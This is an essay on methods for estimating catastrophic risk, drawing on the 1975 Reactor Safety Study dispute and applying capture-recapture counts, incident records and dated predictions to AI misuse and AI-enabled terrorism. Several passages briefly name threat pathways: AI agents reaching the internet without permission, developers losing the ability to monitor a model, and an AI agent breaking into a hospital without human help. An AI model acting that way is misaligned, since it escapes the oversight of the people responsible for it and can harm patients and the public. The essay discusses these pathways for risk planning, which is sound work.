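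### The dispute over the Reactor Safety Study

Critics of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which analyzed nuclear accidents, said that the list of possible accidents was infinite, so no finite analysis deserved trust. Kaplan and Garrick replied that adding a category for unlisted accidents would at least let the two sides discuss the evidence about how often such accidents happen.

The American nuclear regulator asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the reviewers accepted that no fault tree can be complete in a strict mathematical sense, but thought it important that analysts can show that the part they left out is small. They were certain that the study's error bands were too narrow, but couldn't say by how much. Lewis said in a television interview (*Nuclear Reactors*,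 The MacNeil/Lehrer Report) that the group had no reason to think the study had either overstated or understated the risk itself.

EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, agreed with the Lewis group on most issues but was more confident about the numbers. According to its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the study was too optimistic by a factor of less than four, if at all, and was probably too pessimistic. The regulator, the NRC, sided more with the critics. In January 1979 it withdrew any endorsement of the study's Executive Summary and called the peer review behind it inadequate.

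EPRI's position makes some sense, because an incomplete analysis can still overestimate the total. Adding an overlooked accident can only raise the estimate, but pessimistic assumptions about the listed accidents may already have raised it by more. To know whether they have, an analyst needs some idea of how much the overlooked accidents would add, and the two sides couldn't settle that.

Slovic and colleagues list pathways to failure that experts tend to overlook. One is a single event that damages several safeguards at once. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems, which engineers might have expected to fail independently, but their cables ran close together and one fire damaged all five. Another overlooked pathway is the way people respond to safety measures. After engineers build a levee, for instance, more people move onto the flood plain, so floods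 become rarer but each one does much more damage. A company with a good monitoring system could make the same mistake by running more AI agents and checking less of their work.

### When detail makes a scenario seem likelier

Analysts can also go wrong with a scenario that is on the list, by describing it in so much detail that it seems likelier than it is. Suppose that criminals have a 2 per cent chance of disabling some hospital's clinical systems this year. If the story adds a payroll email, a regional hospital, deleted backups, a full emergency department and a stroke patient, and each detail is right half the time given those before it, the chance of the whole story is

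2% × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.06%

Every added detail makes the story less probable, yet many readers will find it more convincing than the bare statement, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

Slovic and colleagues point out that people judge an event as likely when they can easily imagine it, so merely discussing a remote hazard may make it seem more probable, regardless of the evidence. Early leaders in recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, publicly raised the remote possibility of contamination by newly created organisms and soon regretted it. The scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

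The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* makes a similar complaint about AI, arguing that speculative worst cases often shape the expected threats more than what terrorists have done with the technology. Historically, terrorists have preferred tools that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. That was a good reason to doubt elaborate AI plots when the best models were expensive and unreliable, but the reason weakens each year as capable models get cheaper.

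Omitting a scenario makes the total risk look too small, while describing one too vividly makes that scenario's risk look too large. Even if the two errors roughly cancel out in the total, a developer could still spend most of its effort on the wrong danger. Analysts can address omissions by adding scenarios, and excessive vividness by removing details before anyone estimates a probability.

Experts need a concrete story to think about, so removing every detail would go too far. A reasonable compromise is to use the detailed story to find the steps and defences, then estimate the probability of the whole category it represents. It would also help if the people estimating the probabilities were not the ones who wrote the stories, since a writer may become attached to a good plot.

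Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think that the main weakness of current risk analysis is that analysts can't fill in the set of possible catastrophes. They propose generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically, then combining this work with quantitative estimates. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, suggests that insurers might supply the estimates. The American government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. Insurers have practice at pricing disasters that have never happened, but they need someone to describe the disaster first.

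### What each remedy can detect

Broad pathways help a developer prepare for scenarios it hasn't imagined, although they don't detect anything themselves. Meta, for example, plans for losing the ability to monitor a model, whatever the cause. A developer that adopts the pathway "agents reach the internet without permission" doesn't need to guess whether they will do it through a message board or a flaw in a browser. But a pathway like "AI causes a disaster" is too broad, because it covers everything without identifying a step that anyone could test or block.

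**Outside review** can detect what one company has overlooked. It can also give a rough idea of how much everyone has missed, if two teams write their lists separately. Suppose that one team finds 12 pathways, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The standard estimate, which biologists use to count fish in a lake, is

12 × 10 / 8 = 15 pathways in total

The two lists together contain 14 pathways, so about one is missing. If only 4 pathways were on both lists, the estimated total would be 30, of which the lists would contain 18 and miss 12.

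This method assumes that the teams think independently and that every pathway is equally easy to find. Two teams of AI researchers have usually read the same papers and will think of the best-known dangers first. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so the estimate is best read as a minimum. Including people from other fields would help. The Frontier Model Forum suggests consulting experts in areas that frameworks don't yet cover, and Breaking Defense recommends that companies hire specialists in terrorism.

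**Incident records** can reveal current dangers that a selection rule excluded. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the jihadist group Boko Haram has integrated AI into its combat and day-to-day operations. Its attacks may never pass a severity filter designed for pandemics, but they are evidence of what terrorists want from AI. The Forum notes that some developers investigate how people use models after release, and suggests judging any new risk by the same four features. But a filter that excluded conventional attacks the first time will probably exclude them again.

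Records can also help estimate the residual category. Suppose a company has recorded 40 incidents, and 6 of them were each the only one of their kind. A common statistical estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 6/40, or 15 per cent. This is better than asking experts how complete they feel their list is. But the estimate applies only to the sort of incident that companies already record, and a list that covers nearly all of those could still omit the worst catastrophe.

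Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones. Slovic and colleagues cite research from 1962 which found that people living on flood plains tended to treat the floods they had recently experienced as the largest they needed to worry about. An AI company that planned only for another attack like the one on Hugging Face would be reasoning the same way.

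**Published predictions** can reveal mistakes in the scenarios themselves. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. In a pre-mortem, analysts assume that a disaster has happened and work out what could have caused it. The study ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions, described in its summary as "falsifiable", about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur.

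If that attack happens, anyone can compare it with the predictions and see which parts of the pathway the researchers got wrong. Until then, predictions about how an attack will happen are hard to check, and they give little indication of whether one is likely. Testing estimates of likelihood requires many predictions, each with a date and a probability. If forecasters make 20 dated predictions and give each a 10 per cent chance, about two should come true. If eight do, and the events are independent, the forecasters' probabilities were almost certainly too low.

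Nobody can collect 20 results about catastrophes, so the predictions should be about earlier steps. A risk model of hospital attacks could include the probability that, by the end of 2027, some hospital will report a break-in that an AI agent carried out without human help. If that probability was 1 per cent and a hospital reports such a break-in in March, the analysts will know they need to revise the model, possibly before any patient has died.
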